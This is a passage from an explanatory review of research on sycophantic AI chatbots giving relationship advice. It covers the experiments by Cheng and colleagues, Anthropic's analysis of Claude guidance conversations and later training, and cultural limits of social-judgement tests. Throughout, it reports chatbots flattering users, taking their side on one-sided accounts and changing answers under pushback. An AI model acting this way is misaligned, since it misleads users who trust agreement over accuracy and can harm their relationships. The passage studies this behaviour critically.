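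Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how sycophantic advice affects people who receive it. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which the Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

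The table shows how people who received approval compared with those who received criticism.

| | Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants with an imagined conflict also wrote to the other person involved. About 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may be why people became less willing to make amends, though they did not test it directly.

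The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from criticism. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, and the critical version of GPT-4o disapproved of everyone it talked to. Those results show that people's views moved towards the position the researchers had assigned to the chatbot, but not that the approving version was less accurate.

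Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"), describes an October 2026 study by Braden Hall and William Hart that added an ordinary chatbot. In the study, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The default chatbot had about the same effect as the validating one on enjoyment and on how hard people thought.

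### One side of the story

Developers can study real conversations that outside researchers can't see. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. About 12% of these concerned relationships. A Claude model used as an automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of all the guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships.

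In some of the relationship conversations, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had heard only the user's account. In others, it helped users find romantic interest in ordinary friendliness because they asked it to. In the first error, Claude lacked the other person's account and was overconfident in judging without it, when it could have said that it didn't know what that person would say. The second error looks more like compliance than misreading, though the transcripts alone can't show what Claude would have concluded without the request.

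Anthropic also points to pressure from users. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if pushback has the same effect everywhere, the extra six percentage points of pushback would raise the rate of sycophancy by only about half a point, which is very little of the difference between topics. Something else about relationship conversations must matter more, such as the one-sided accounts or how much users want to hear that they are right.

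Anthropic used these patterns to write training examples for later models. It then tested the models on real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Each model continued a conversation from the middle as if the previous replies were its own. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

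The improvement is encouraging, but the test may exaggerate it, because selecting conversations that earlier models failed on tends to make those models look worse than they usually are. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the change came from the new training examples, since many other things changed between the two models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 are newer than any model in these studies of advice, so the sycophancy rates may not apply to them.

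The 25% can't be compared directly with the rates Cheng and colleagues found. Anthropic's grader checked whole conversations for things like unwillingness to push back and undeserved praise, while Cheng and colleagues counted explicit endorsements of an action.

### Whose feelings count as typical

A social test with one correct answer assumes a particular set of norms. Mittelstädt and colleagues point out that a high score on their test means agreement with Western experts, and that the chatbots may therefore be biased towards Western standards. One item from the tests used by Schlegel and colleagues asks what a newcomer should do when nobody at work is particularly friendly. One of the options, making an effort to talk to people, may be good advice in many offices, but not in one where newcomers are expected to wait for senior colleagues to approach them.

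The research on sycophancy has the same limitation. Cheng and colleagues recruited only English-speaking participants in the United States and warn that their results may not hold where social norms are very different. How often models side with users also depends on whose verdict counts as right. The researchers got similar results when they replaced the Reddit forum's verdicts with those of paid online workers, but that is a fairly limited check on cultural differences.

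None of these studies compares how accurately models judge people from different cultures. To do that, researchers would need to ask people from each culture about situations in their own culture, then score the model against each group's answers. Translating a test, as in the earlier comparison of five languages, isn't enough because the answer key stays the same.

A chatbot may misjudge someone from an unfamiliar background because the user left out a fact, such as that a friend's family expects an apology in person. If the user mentions this and the chatbot still assumes that a text message will do, it has misread the friend. Giving models more information about people also carries a risk. Zou warns that a model that builds a picture of its user could rely on stereotypes and misjudge what that person needs, and the same could happen with the people a user describes.

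### Whether users trust the right answers

Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's trust in a chatbot depends on whether it agrees with them rather than whether it is right, which makes its errors more harmful. In the imagined conflicts, the approving reply contradicted the forum's verdict, yet people rated it higher in quality, trusted its source more and expected to use that source again. Trust rose modestly, by about 6–9% in the two experiments for which the paper gives percentages.

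People were also poor at noticing the flattery. They described the approving and critical chatbots as objective equally often. This may be partly because the models seldom told users directly that they were right. One user asked whether they had been wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the behaviour was unconventional but seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. A user could easily mistake an answer like that for neutral analysis.

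In one of the experiments, participants read identical replies but were told that either a person or an AI system had written them. They trusted the replies less when they thought an AI system had written them, but approval and criticism influenced them just as much. People who thought their adviser was objective were influenced more than others.

These experiments measured whether people trusted a verdict on their own behaviour, not whether they could tell a correct account of somebody else's thoughts from an incorrect one. Testing that would require asking the other person. Cheng and colleagues studied single interactions, and Anthropic had only transcripts, so neither could see whether users revised their trust after acting on the advice. A friend's response to an apology might teach a user something about the chatbot's judgement, but a user the chatbot persuaded not to apologise may never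 find out how the friend would have responded.
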